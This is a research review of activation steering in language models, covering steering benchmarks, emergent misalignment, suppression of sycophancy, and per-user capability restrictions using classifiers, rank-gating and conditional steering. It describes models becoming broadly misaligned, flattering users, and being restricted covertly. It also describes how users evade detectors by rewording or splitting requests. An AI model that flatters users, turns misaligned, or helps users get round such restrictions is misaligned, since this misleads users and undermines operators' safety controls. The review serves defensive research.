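Fan and colleagues' dataset, ASTEER, includes more ordinary surface features, such as numbered lists and closing questions. It has 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels:

- Low-level concepts concern form, such as writing in uppercase, using emojis or giving exactly three bullet points.
- Mid-level concepts concern how a reply proceeds, such as asking a clarifying question, giving a warning or explaining by analogy.
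- High-level concepts concern persona, topic or overall framing, such as answering as a lawyer, mentioning physics or weighing risks against benefits.

Fan and colleagues steered three small models on the same 50 prompts, using difference-in-means vectors at 45 strengths and linear-classifier vectors at 18, which produced 1.4 million replies. GPT-5 nano labelled each reply as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the reply no longer makes sense as an answer). The researchers excluded every combination of prompt and concept for which the unsteered model already succeeded, which removes some of the advantage that common behaviours have.

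These are the success rates for difference in means, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.67 | 10.32 | 24.05 | 23.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.17 | 12.21 | 29.66 | 27.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.08 | 9.15 | 20.58 | 19.54 |

Steering succeeded a little less than half as often for surface features as for the more abstract concepts, and it worked best at the middle level, by a small margin, in all three models. Vectors from the linear classifier gave the same ordering.

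The rates look low because they appear to pool all the strengths, including those far too weak or far too strong. If a concept worked on every prompt at five of the 45 strengths and failed at the rest, its success rate would be 11%. The gap between levels may therefore arise because steering can produce surface features, but only over a narrower range of strengths.

ASTEER's levels also contain separate behaviours, such as answering as a lawyer and using emojis, whereas SteerEval's levels are versions of the same target. The low-level behaviours in ASTEER vary in difficulty, too. They include answering in Chinese, which Srivastav achieved reliably in some Qwen models, and giving exactly three bullet points, which Fan and colleagues describe as seemingly impossible and deliberately kept to cover hard cases.

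Those two examples suggest that a behaviour's abstraction matters less than whether the same push is appropriate at every token. A push towards Chinese is appropriate throughout the reply, but a push towards bullet points is appropriate only three times and then has to stop, which a constant vector can't do because it doesn't track the count. Many high-level targets don't require this kind of timing. For example, a reply can mention physics anywhere, in any words, and any number of times.

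### When the direction changes with the question

Some behaviours may be hard to steer because the direction representing them varies with the subject of the conversation. The distance between the positive and negative examples is a less promising explanation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* compared this distance with the strength of the resulting trait across 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship, contrary to the earlier finding that greater separation helps.

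Robertson and colleagues measure directional disagreement with the ratio γ / A, where γ is how well a concept's difference vectors agree within a question and A is how well they agree overall. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of vectors come from the same question, so A almost entirely measures agreement across questions. When the ratio is high, the vectors for any one question point in roughly the same direction, but that direction changes from question to question.

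A difference in means averages over all the questions, so the resulting vector can be a poor match for each one. Suppose the correct direction for each question is 0.6 times a shared unit vector plus 0.8 times a unit vector specific to that question, with all these unit vectors orthogonal. The average over 100 questions points almost exactly along the shared vector, and its cosine with the correct direction for any one question is only 0.61. Each unit of steering therefore moves the activation 0.61 in the correct direction and 0.80 perpendicular to it. Increasing the coefficient increases both, so the model may become incoherent before it expresses the concept strongly.

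This would help explain why concepts with more directional disagreement tended to steer worse and take longer to tune.

On average, 42% of the variation in direction came from the question, 16% from the wording of the prompt pair, and 42% from particular combinations of the two. Better prompts can therefore directly remove only a small part of the problem. On eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, reweighting the prompt pairs raised the steering score by 0.1 points out of 100, and dropping the least consistent pair lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the main axis on which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8 points. That axis was nearly perpendicular to the concept, because it represents how the questions vary rather than what they have in common.

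The ratio can reflect disagreement between prompt pairs as well as rotation between questions. In Gemma 3 27B, it was 0.73 for "hallucinating", so vectors from the same question agreed less than vectors in general. Disagreement between prompt pairs can cause this because two vectors from the same question always come from different prompt pairs, while vectors from different questions sometimes share one. A low ratio can therefore indicate a stable direction, inconsistent prompts, or both. Robertson and colleagues did find that the prompt pairs for "hallucinating" fell into separate groups.

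In the study, specific concepts tended to have high ratios and steer badly, while abstract ones tended to have low ratios and steer well, but the pattern is rough. In Gemma 3 27B, habits such as citing media sources (1.18) and adding numbers (1.15) had the highest ratios. But constantly bringing up cryptography, which is hardly more abstract, had one of the lowest (0.74). "Evil", one of the most general concepts tested, had a ratio of 1.02 in that model and about 1.18 in the other two.

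### Failures of search and of method

Robertson and colleagues argue that many apparent failures of steering occur because experimenters fix one layer and try only a few coefficients, so they miss a useful combination of layer and coefficient that often exists.

Each setting's score was the average of two ratings out of 100, one for the concept and one for coherence. An optimiser tried 50 settings per concept, each combining any layer with one of nine coefficients, and used earlier results to choose what to try next. It needed 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found. Restricting it to the 15 layers where the difference vectors agreed most reduced this to 8.2 trials and changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average. The restriction noticeably lowered the best score in eight of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

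The argument is convincing for Gemma 3 27B. The best steering score was at least 74.2 for each of the 20 concepts. "Apathetic" had the lowest, and written instructions for that concept averaged only 63.7. Even a tendency to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer scored 81.9, compared with 86.1 for written instructions.

It is less convincing for the other models. A fluent reply that ignores the concept scores about 50, because coherence makes up half of the score. After the same kind of search, "evil" reached only 55.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 59.9 in Llama 3.3 70B. Either a good setting lay outside the optimiser's search range, or no single difference-in-means vector works well for "evil" in those models.

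How experimenters extract a vector can matter as much as where they apply it. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of particular places, personas, experts in academic fields, and moods. To make a vector for fear of marriage, for example, they compared prompts that began by telling the model to personify someone afraid of marriage with prompts that lacked this instruction.

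Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which tell the model that its turn has come: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Earlier researchers had read the activations at one of these tokens and used it for every concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the model, examples and learning method the same and changed only the token. These are the percentages of concepts that they steered successfully in Llama 3.1 8B:

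| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Steering with the opening marker succeeds about as often for fears as for moods. With the closing marker, nearly every mood is steerable but nine in ten fears are not. An experimenter who used only the closing marker would naturally conclude that a general mood has a usable direction while a fear of one particular thing does not.

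Davarmanesh and colleagues' own method chooses a token separately at each layer, taking the one with the most attention to the added instruction. This raised the average success rate to 78.2%. The instruction also affects some prompts more than others. For example, an instruction to fear snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but not to "What color is the sky?" They therefore weighted each example by its attention to the instruction instead of weighting all examples equally, which raised the success rate above 90%. They report that choosing the token by attention also improved four other ways of learning the vector, including difference in means.

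These results call for caution when comparing levels using the same steering settings for all of them. SteerEval steered every target at the same layer of a given model, but the best layer for a single word may differ from the best layer for a personality trait. The low scores for exact wording might improve with a wider search of settings, as they already did with trained vectors. However, none of the 512 concepts tested by Davarmanesh and colleagues required a particular word, so the improvements they found may not apply to exact wording.

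### Why a general target can be easy or hard

A general target is easier to induce because many different replies satisfy it. A model can express autonomy by describing its own choices, refusing to defer or encouraging the user to decide, and the steering vector only has to make one of these more likely. A precisely defined version of the same target rules out nearly all of those replies.

The same variety can make a general target harder to steer. If the model represents autonomy differently in questions about careers and questions about cooking, the average direction will fit neither well. Generality alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome. A professional tone and "evil" both describe a whole manner of responding, yet in Llama 3.3 70B the best scores were 93.5 for the professional tone and 59.9 for "evil". The professional tone had the lowest directional disagreement of the 20 concepts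 in that model, at 0.96, and "evil" had one of the highest. Safety training is another possible reason for the gap, since developers train models to sound professional and to resist acting evil.

Steering toward an exact target can fail even when the target's direction is stable, because a constant push can't control when the word appears or how often. The results from SteerEval and ASTEER are compatible with both this explanation and one in which the direction rotates. Steering would need different vectors for different contexts if the direction rotates, and would need to switch on and off during the reply if the problem is timing.

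Breadth is different from both specification level and directional disagreement, so the poor results for exact wording are no reason to expect Python to be harder to steer than coding.

### General and narrow misalignment

Research on fine-tuning comes closer to comparing a general behaviour with a narrow one within it. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one domain, such as insecure code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The training examples show only the narrow behaviour, but the model learns a much more general one.

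Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training method that would keep the behaviour narrow. They suspected that the usual learning-rate schedule might happen to lead to the general solution even when an equally good narrow one was available. They tried 29 schedules on one model and one domain, and none improved alignment on unrelated questions while matching or lowering the training loss.

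They also compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated evaluation prompts. This would be expected if fine-tuning had added much the same vector whatever the topic, so that misbehaviour in different domains shared a large component. The effect was uneven, though, and activations from before fine-tuning could predict which evaluation questions would elicit misbehaviour. The general tendency evidently interacts with what the model already represents about each question.

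A failure to find a narrow solution by changing the schedule doesn't prove that none exists, since different training data might produce one. The misalignment itself may also be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In one experiment, a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because of differences in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature, so claims about any single "misalignment direction" call for caution.

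If the shared component is real, steering against misalignment in general might also reduce insecure code. Reducing insecure code without affecting misalignment elsewhere would require a vector that isolates the narrow tendency. The fine-tuning runs did not isolate it, even though the training data contained only insecure code. Comparing a model that misbehaves only in code with one that misbehaves everywhere would give a better contrast, but someone would first have to produce the narrowly misaligned model.

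### From inducing a behaviour to removing it

As with code, a vector can induce a behaviour by triggering one form of it, but must prevent every form to remove it. Suppose a model can flatter a user in ten ways, and each appears independently in 2% of replies, so that about 18% of replies contain some flattery. A vector can induce flattery in nearly every reply by triggering just one of the ten, but a vector that eliminates eight of them still leaves flattery in about 4% of replies.

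Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to consist of several behaviours. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes work that found separate difference-in-means directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. It also describes work that distinguishes sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In Robertson and colleagues' study, sycophancy was one of the concepts whose direction consistently depended on the question.

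*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested whether the same directions could both induce and remove forms of sycophancy. For each form, it took the main directions along which activations differed from those of a neutral run. Adding eight of these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one form and 86% for another. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the behaviour by less than 7%.

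The forms of sycophancy shared a dominant common direction. The researchers conclude that the model represents the behaviour redundantly, because the directions they found are enough to produce it but other parts of the activations can sustain it without them. A high score for inducing a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that ablating the same vector will stop it. This also applies to the scores in SteerEval and ASTEER.

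A shared direction can also include behaviour that the operator wants to keep. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a vector meant to target sycophancy captured agreement in general. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when prompts had a casual framing, but only 5% of the time when they had a neutral one. Steering against sycophancy reduced the model's agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 3% under the casual framing and by 30% under the neutral one. Steering therefore did much more damage where there was almost no sycophancy to remove, and an operator who steers every conversation would do that damage in all the ordinary ones.

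*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a small test of suppressing one reasoning behaviour, checking an answer from several perspectives. Subtracting a latent for this behaviour at every step of a model's reasoning reduced the number of such checks from 13 to 9 per response, so the suppression was only partial. Accuracy on a 30-problem competition mathematics exam also fell, from 46.7% to 43.3%, but that is a difference of one problem, so the loss of accuracy is uncertain.

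The order of difficulty across specification levels may reverse when the goal is to suppress a behaviour rather than induce it. An exact phrase is the hardest target to induce with a difference in means, but an operator can block it without steering, by preventing the model from choosing the tokens that would complete it. Blocking a phrase achieves very little if the aim is to suppress a broader behaviour. A model that can't write "(i.e.," can still repeat itself in other words, and one that can't write "great question" can still praise the user. ASTEER's targets include both frequent use of hedging words such as "might" and avoidance of them. Comparing the two could directly test how inducing differs from suppressing, but the results by level combine them with the other mid-level concepts.

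Operators can sometimes suppress an unwanted behaviour by steering towards one that is incompatible with it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes an experiment in which Kelkar and colleagues steered models towards personas marked by doubt and scrutiny. The persona vectors reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector aimed at sycophancy itself, and they preserved accuracy when the user was right. They were largely independent of the sycophancy direction. A sceptical persona may discourage several forms of flattery at once, including some the operator never identified, but it could also make the model doubt users who deserve to be believed.

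<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: this section leaves out Turner and Soligo's work and its stability and efficiency measurements, which the brief asked for. The research tool marked their 2026 paper "not to be used", and the post at S11 reports the same line of work, so I did not draw on it. If the bar covers only that one address, the post's findings belong under "General and narrow misalignment". -->

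## Restricting capabilities for some users of a deployed model

A security researcher testing a company's servers and an anonymous user planning to break into them may send a model the same request. Steering or retraining that applies to every conversation affects both users in the same way. To help only the researcher, an operator has to make the model's behavior depend on who is asking.

Policy researchers call restricting a model's capabilities for some users "differential access". In cybersecurity, the aim is to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, give selected defenders managed access to riskier ones, and deny the riskiest to nearly everyone by default. The available controls differ in how much of the model's work they affect. Limiting how many requests a user can send, or how much text the model can read at once, weakens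 the model at every task. A classifier that detects requests about cyberattacks affects much less but is harder to build.

Steering seems well suited to restricting capabilities for only some users, because an operator can add a vector while answering one user and leave it out for the next, using a single copy of the weights.

### Access by user in late 2026

In practice, developers mostly vary the filters around a model or offer a different model. In June 2026, Anthropic released two forms of a model with the same weights. The public form, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted cyber defenders get the other form, Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the cybersecurity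 ones.

By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered three tiers: one for defensive work such as malware analysis, one for authorised attacks that test a system's security, and one for similar tests on critical systems such as power grids. A company's administrators can assign access by role or workspace, so colleagues can have different restrictions on the same model. Approved users can still expect some wrongful blocks. Anthropic describes the benefit as "reduced blocking classifiers", so the documented difference between users is in these classifiers.

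OpenAI also offers vetted defenders a separate model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions responded to requests for advanced cybersecurity work. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests, the same model without its system-level cyber guardrails to 2%, and the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing these guardrails made almost no difference, presumably because the model itself still refused. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) announces another specialised model, trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities.

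No major developer seems to have documented steering as a lasting production control on capabilities. The closest case is a restriction on Fable 5 that lasted about two days. Willison (2026) quotes the original version of the model's system card, the document describing its safety tests. In it, Anthropic stated that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The quoted passage doesn't specify how much the restriction relied on steering. The restriction also depended on the topic of the request, not on who the user was.

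Anthropic did not plan to tell users when the restriction was active. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected that they could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing. Anthropic apologised, and its revised *System Card* (2026) describes a fallback to another model instead.

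The objection was to secrecy, so the reversal isn't evidence that steering failed technically. However, secrecy is a particular risk with steering because users can recognise a refusal but may not notice that a steered model's plausible answer is worse. An operator who steers some users' requests would have to tell those users separately.

### Turning down parts of a model

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) tried to vary capabilities inside the model without steering. They modified Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, so that an operator could reduce parts of its computation by different amounts for different users. Each layer's feed-forward block contains three weight matrices, which gives 84 adjustable sites with ten levels each.

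The method rewrites each matrix W as a sum of simple components. For an input x,

Wx ≈ (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (a_r·x)b_r

Each component measures how much of one input pattern, a, is present and adds a matching amount of one output direction, b. The number of components, r, is the rank. Lowering a site's level drops components from the end of the list. If a matrix had four components and a user's level kept two, the model would compute only the first two for that user. Lower levels keep a subset of the components that higher levels keep, so lowering a site's level only removes computation.

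Unlike directional ablation, lowering a site's rank affects only one matrix, so other layers may still supply the same information. It also requires extra training beforehand. Vanagas and colleagues trained the model while lowering the rank of random sites, so that it would stay usable when components were missing.

A restriction is a list of 84 levels, and there are 10⁸⁴ possible lists. To search them, the researchers first estimated how much each component contributes to the model's margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the alternatives. They multiplied each component's activation by the rate at which the margin changes with that activation. To predict the effect of any level at any site, they added up the estimates for the components that level drops. All the estimates come from a single forward and backward pass through the model.

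These estimates predicted the ranking of the measured effects fairly well (rank correlation 0.61) but understated the large effects. Vanagas and colleagues therefore used them only to help choose which sites to test. They measured those sites individually, then built combinations step by step. The search rewarded lower accuracy on one domain of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and penalised it on seven MMLU subjects. It was meant to reject any restriction that raised perplexity on ordinary text by more than 10%.

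### What held-out questions showed

A search over so many settings will find some that work only on the questions used to choose them. To measure this, Vanagas and colleagues split each set of questions in half, searched on one half, and used the other only for the final results.

Suppression shrank by about half or more on the held-out questions. The biology restriction lowered biology accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on the search half but only 3.8 on the held-out half. For chemistry, the loss fell from 16.0 points to 5.3. The cybersecurity restriction lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the search half but raised it by 1.0 on the held-out half.

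The table shows the percentage points lost on held-out questions, so negative numbers are gains. "Related" covers college biology, chemistry and computer science, and "unrelated" covers philosophy, history, law and economics.

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related | Unrelated | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
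| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

Even the restrictions that worked left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. The biology restriction lowered accuracy from about 65% to 61%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. In chemistry, the drop was about 11 of 204 questions.

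The restrictions were not selective either. All three lowered biology scores by almost the same amount, and the biology restriction lowered chemistry scores by more points than biology scores. The cybersecurity restriction slightly weakened the model at biology and chemistry but did not weaken it at cybersecurity.

Vanagas and colleagues investigated why cybersecurity resisted suppression. They tested each site separately at each of its nine reduced levels. Among the interventions that kept perplexity within the limit, a strong one moved the cybersecurity margin only 36% as far as the average for biology and chemistry. But the unrestricted model answered only 43% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. On the questions it had answered correctly, cybersecurity behaved much like biology, and chemistry was unusually easy to disrupt. Part of the apparent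 resistance therefore came from the model's low starting score, and it is weak evidence about how broad each field is.

### Combining restrictions

A user may be subject to several restrictions at once. Vanagas and colleagues combine two restrictions by taking the lower of the two levels at each site. If withdrawing computation could never raise accuracy, the combination would suppress each target at least as well as either restriction alone.

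That condition does not always hold. Turning down a single site raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements. Even so, combining restrictions usually maintained or deepened suppression. In 180 comparisons between a combination and one of the restrictions in it, the combination was weaker on held-out questions in only 35, and never by more than 2.4 points. On average, combining restrictions deepened suppression by 2.8 points in biology and chemistry and by 1.8 in cybersecurity.

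Some of that extra suppression may be general damage to the model. Every combination of separately chosen restrictions exceeded the 10% limit on the increase in perplexity, and all three together raised perplexity by 37%. In SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, no single restriction changed the score on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but the three together lowered it by 17.1.

Individually harmless restrictions can cause errors together because a model's answer depends on which option scores highest, not on how far ahead it is. Suppose that the correct answer leads by 1.0, and that each of two restrictions reduces the lead by 0.6:

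| Restrictions | Lead of the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Correct |
| First only | 0.4 | Correct |
| Second only | 0.4 | Correct |
| Both | −0.2 | Wrong |

If every question had this lead, accuracy would be 100% under either restriction and 0% under both, even though the restrictions' effects only add up. Real questions have a range of leads, so the loss is usually smaller. Qwen answered 92 questions from the related subjects correctly under the biology and chemistry restrictions separately, but got three of them wrong when the restrictions were combined. Accuracy tests can't reveal this risk in advance, but a fall in the average lead could be a warning sign.

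Restrictions that work on each user separately can fail when users share answers. If one user is restricted on biology and another on cybersecurity, they can get help with both by sending each question to whoever isn't restricted on that subject. In the Qwen experiment, some restrictions turned down entirely different sites, so combining them by taking the higher level at each site restored the full model.

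### Removing skills from robot policies

Vanagas and colleagues measured side effects only as averages over several subjects. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, measured them separately for each skill they wanted to keep. They studied robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and tried to remove the ability to do one of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer.

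They edited weights rather than activations. For each task, they trained a specialist model and subtracted the weights it had started from, which gave a skill vector τ. They then subtracted a multiple of this vector from the weights of a policy that could do all ten tasks:

θ_edited = θ − ατ

At α = 1, the edit cut the success rate on five of the ten tasks to 15% or less, while the tasks it did not target kept more than half of their original success on average. It failed to remove three tasks. For the remaining two, it removed the target task but also ruined every other task.

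The researchers then chose the best α for each of the five removable tasks and tested the edits from new starting positions. Each target task failed in all 20 attempts. The other nine tasks kept an average of 52% of their original success, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another. Four of the five edits reduced success on at least one other task to zero. An operator who checked only the target task would have counted all five edits as complete successes.

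Average similarity between skill vectors clearly did not explain how this damage differed across the four families of tasks that Wang and colleagues tested. The average cosine was about 0.01 in all four, so the vectors were nearly at right angles, yet average success on the tasks the researchers meant to keep ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. The highest figure is inflated because it includes edits that failed to remove their targets.

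Two weight changes at right angles can still affect the same skill, because the cosine compares only the changes themselves, while the damage depends on what each change does to computations that another skill needs. Selectivity broke down in some task families, and Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the tasks shared movements or intermediate steps. Small errors also compound in robots, because a slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image.

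Removing several skills together did much more damage: with two removed, success on the others fell to 10%, and with three or more the policy failed at everything, even though the researchers had scaled down the combined vector. Merged steering vectors had also mostly failed in Llama 2. For one task, average success on the other tasks was 74% with subtraction and 88% with a method that trained on examples of both the skill to remove and the skills to keep. Explicitly protecting neighbouring skills may therefore help, but the operator must know which ones to protect.

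The removed skill was also easy to restore. After 250 steps of further training, an edited policy succeeded at the task it had lost in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the task still failed every time.

### Steering only when a detector recognises the topic

The restrictions that Vanagas and colleagues tested apply to all of a user's requests, so someone without access to hazardous biology also gets a weaker model for history. Conditional steering avoids most of this by leaving the model unchanged until a detector recognises a particular topic. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a way to make models refuse selected kinds of request. In simplified form, it uses a condition vector c to recognise the topic and a separate vector v to change the response:

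if h·c > t, then h ← h + αv

Here t is a threshold. Below it, the residual stream h stays as it was.

Later methods use different detectors and interventions. Vauban, a software library, offers one version that uses the same direction to detect and steer, and another, called AdaSteer, that uses a separate direction for each. The best direction for recognising a harmful request may not be the best one for changing the answer. Gated activation redirection, the method that succeeded on WMDP, uses a separate text encoder as its detector. Fable 5's classifiers are similar, but they send the request to another model instead of steering.

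An operator could combine detectors with per-user access. With one detector and one vector for each restricted topic k, the rule would be

h ← h − Σ_k r_k g_k α_k v_k

The value of r_k is 1 if the user lacks access to topic k, and g_k is 1 if the detector for that topic fires; each is 0 otherwise. A vetted security researcher would have r = 0 for cybersecurity, so the model would answer normally even when the detector fired. For users without access, the model's behavior would change only on requests the detector flagged.

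The vector acts only on requests the detector flags, so the effect it would have on requests about history or cookery no longer matters. Breadth is still a problem for the detector, though, because the operator has to decide whether it should flag all of cybersecurity or only attacks, which are much harder to recognise.

Suppose that 1,000 requests concern cybersecurity and 20 of them are dangerous. A detector for the whole field might catch all 20 but would also restrict the 980 harmless requests. A detector for attacks might miss two of the dangerous requests but wrongly flag only 5% of the harmless ones, or 49. A user could also try to evade detection by repeatedly rewording a request. If each version had an independent 10% chance of getting through, ten versions would give a 65% chance that at least one did.

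Anthropic has faced this choice with biology. Its earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because the skills used to design gene therapies could also help someone design dangerous viruses. It therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests, accepted that this was too broad, and said it hoped to narrow the restriction later.

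Checking who a user is gives the operator information that the text of a request lacks. If the operator can reliably identify legitimate biologists, it can exempt them from a broad restriction that still applies to everyone else. These checks are less useful for students, independent researchers and others who have a good reason to ask but cannot easily prove it.

### One broad restriction or many narrow ones

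A single broad restriction is simpler to build and test because it needs only one detector and one vector. Users also find it harder to evade by moving to a neighbouring topic. However, they lose all the legitimate work within the field, and an operator who wants to restore part of it has to lift the whole restriction or add an exception.

Narrow restrictions allow finer distinctions between users, such as permitting malware analysis while blocking exploit development. But ten restrictions that an operator can switch on or off independently produce 1,024 possible combinations, including 45 pairs. If the restrictions act on every request, testing each one separately isn't enough, because side effects that look harmless alone can add up.

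Detectors reduce this problem because most requests will trigger one restriction or none, but their false alarms accumulate. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, a user subject to all ten will have at least one restriction applied to 9.6% of harmless requests. Requests that span several topics may also trigger several vectors at once, which is when combined damage is most likely.

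Before relying on either design, an operator would need to measure:

- **Suppression on new questions.** The operator should choose settings on one set and report results on another, using the same dangerous questions to compare broad and narrow restrictions.
- **Damage to each neighbouring skill.** The report should include the worst result as well as the average. For a restriction on attacks, the neighbours include patching software and analysing malware.
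- **The combinations that users will actually have.** These tests should record the lead of correct answers as well as accuracy, and include requests that trigger several detectors.
- **Misses and false alarms near the boundary.** Comparing attacks with questions about history would make almost any detector look accurate. The harder test compares attacks with defensive work on the same systems.
- **The effect of the vector itself.** A random vector of equal strength behind the same detector would show whether the chosen direction matters.
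- **Success after repeated attempts.** Testers should reword requests, divide tasks into harmless-looking steps and pool answers from users with different access.
- **Performance on whole tasks.** A restriction that barely changes individual answers may still cause a long task to fail, or leave enough ability to complete a dangerous one.
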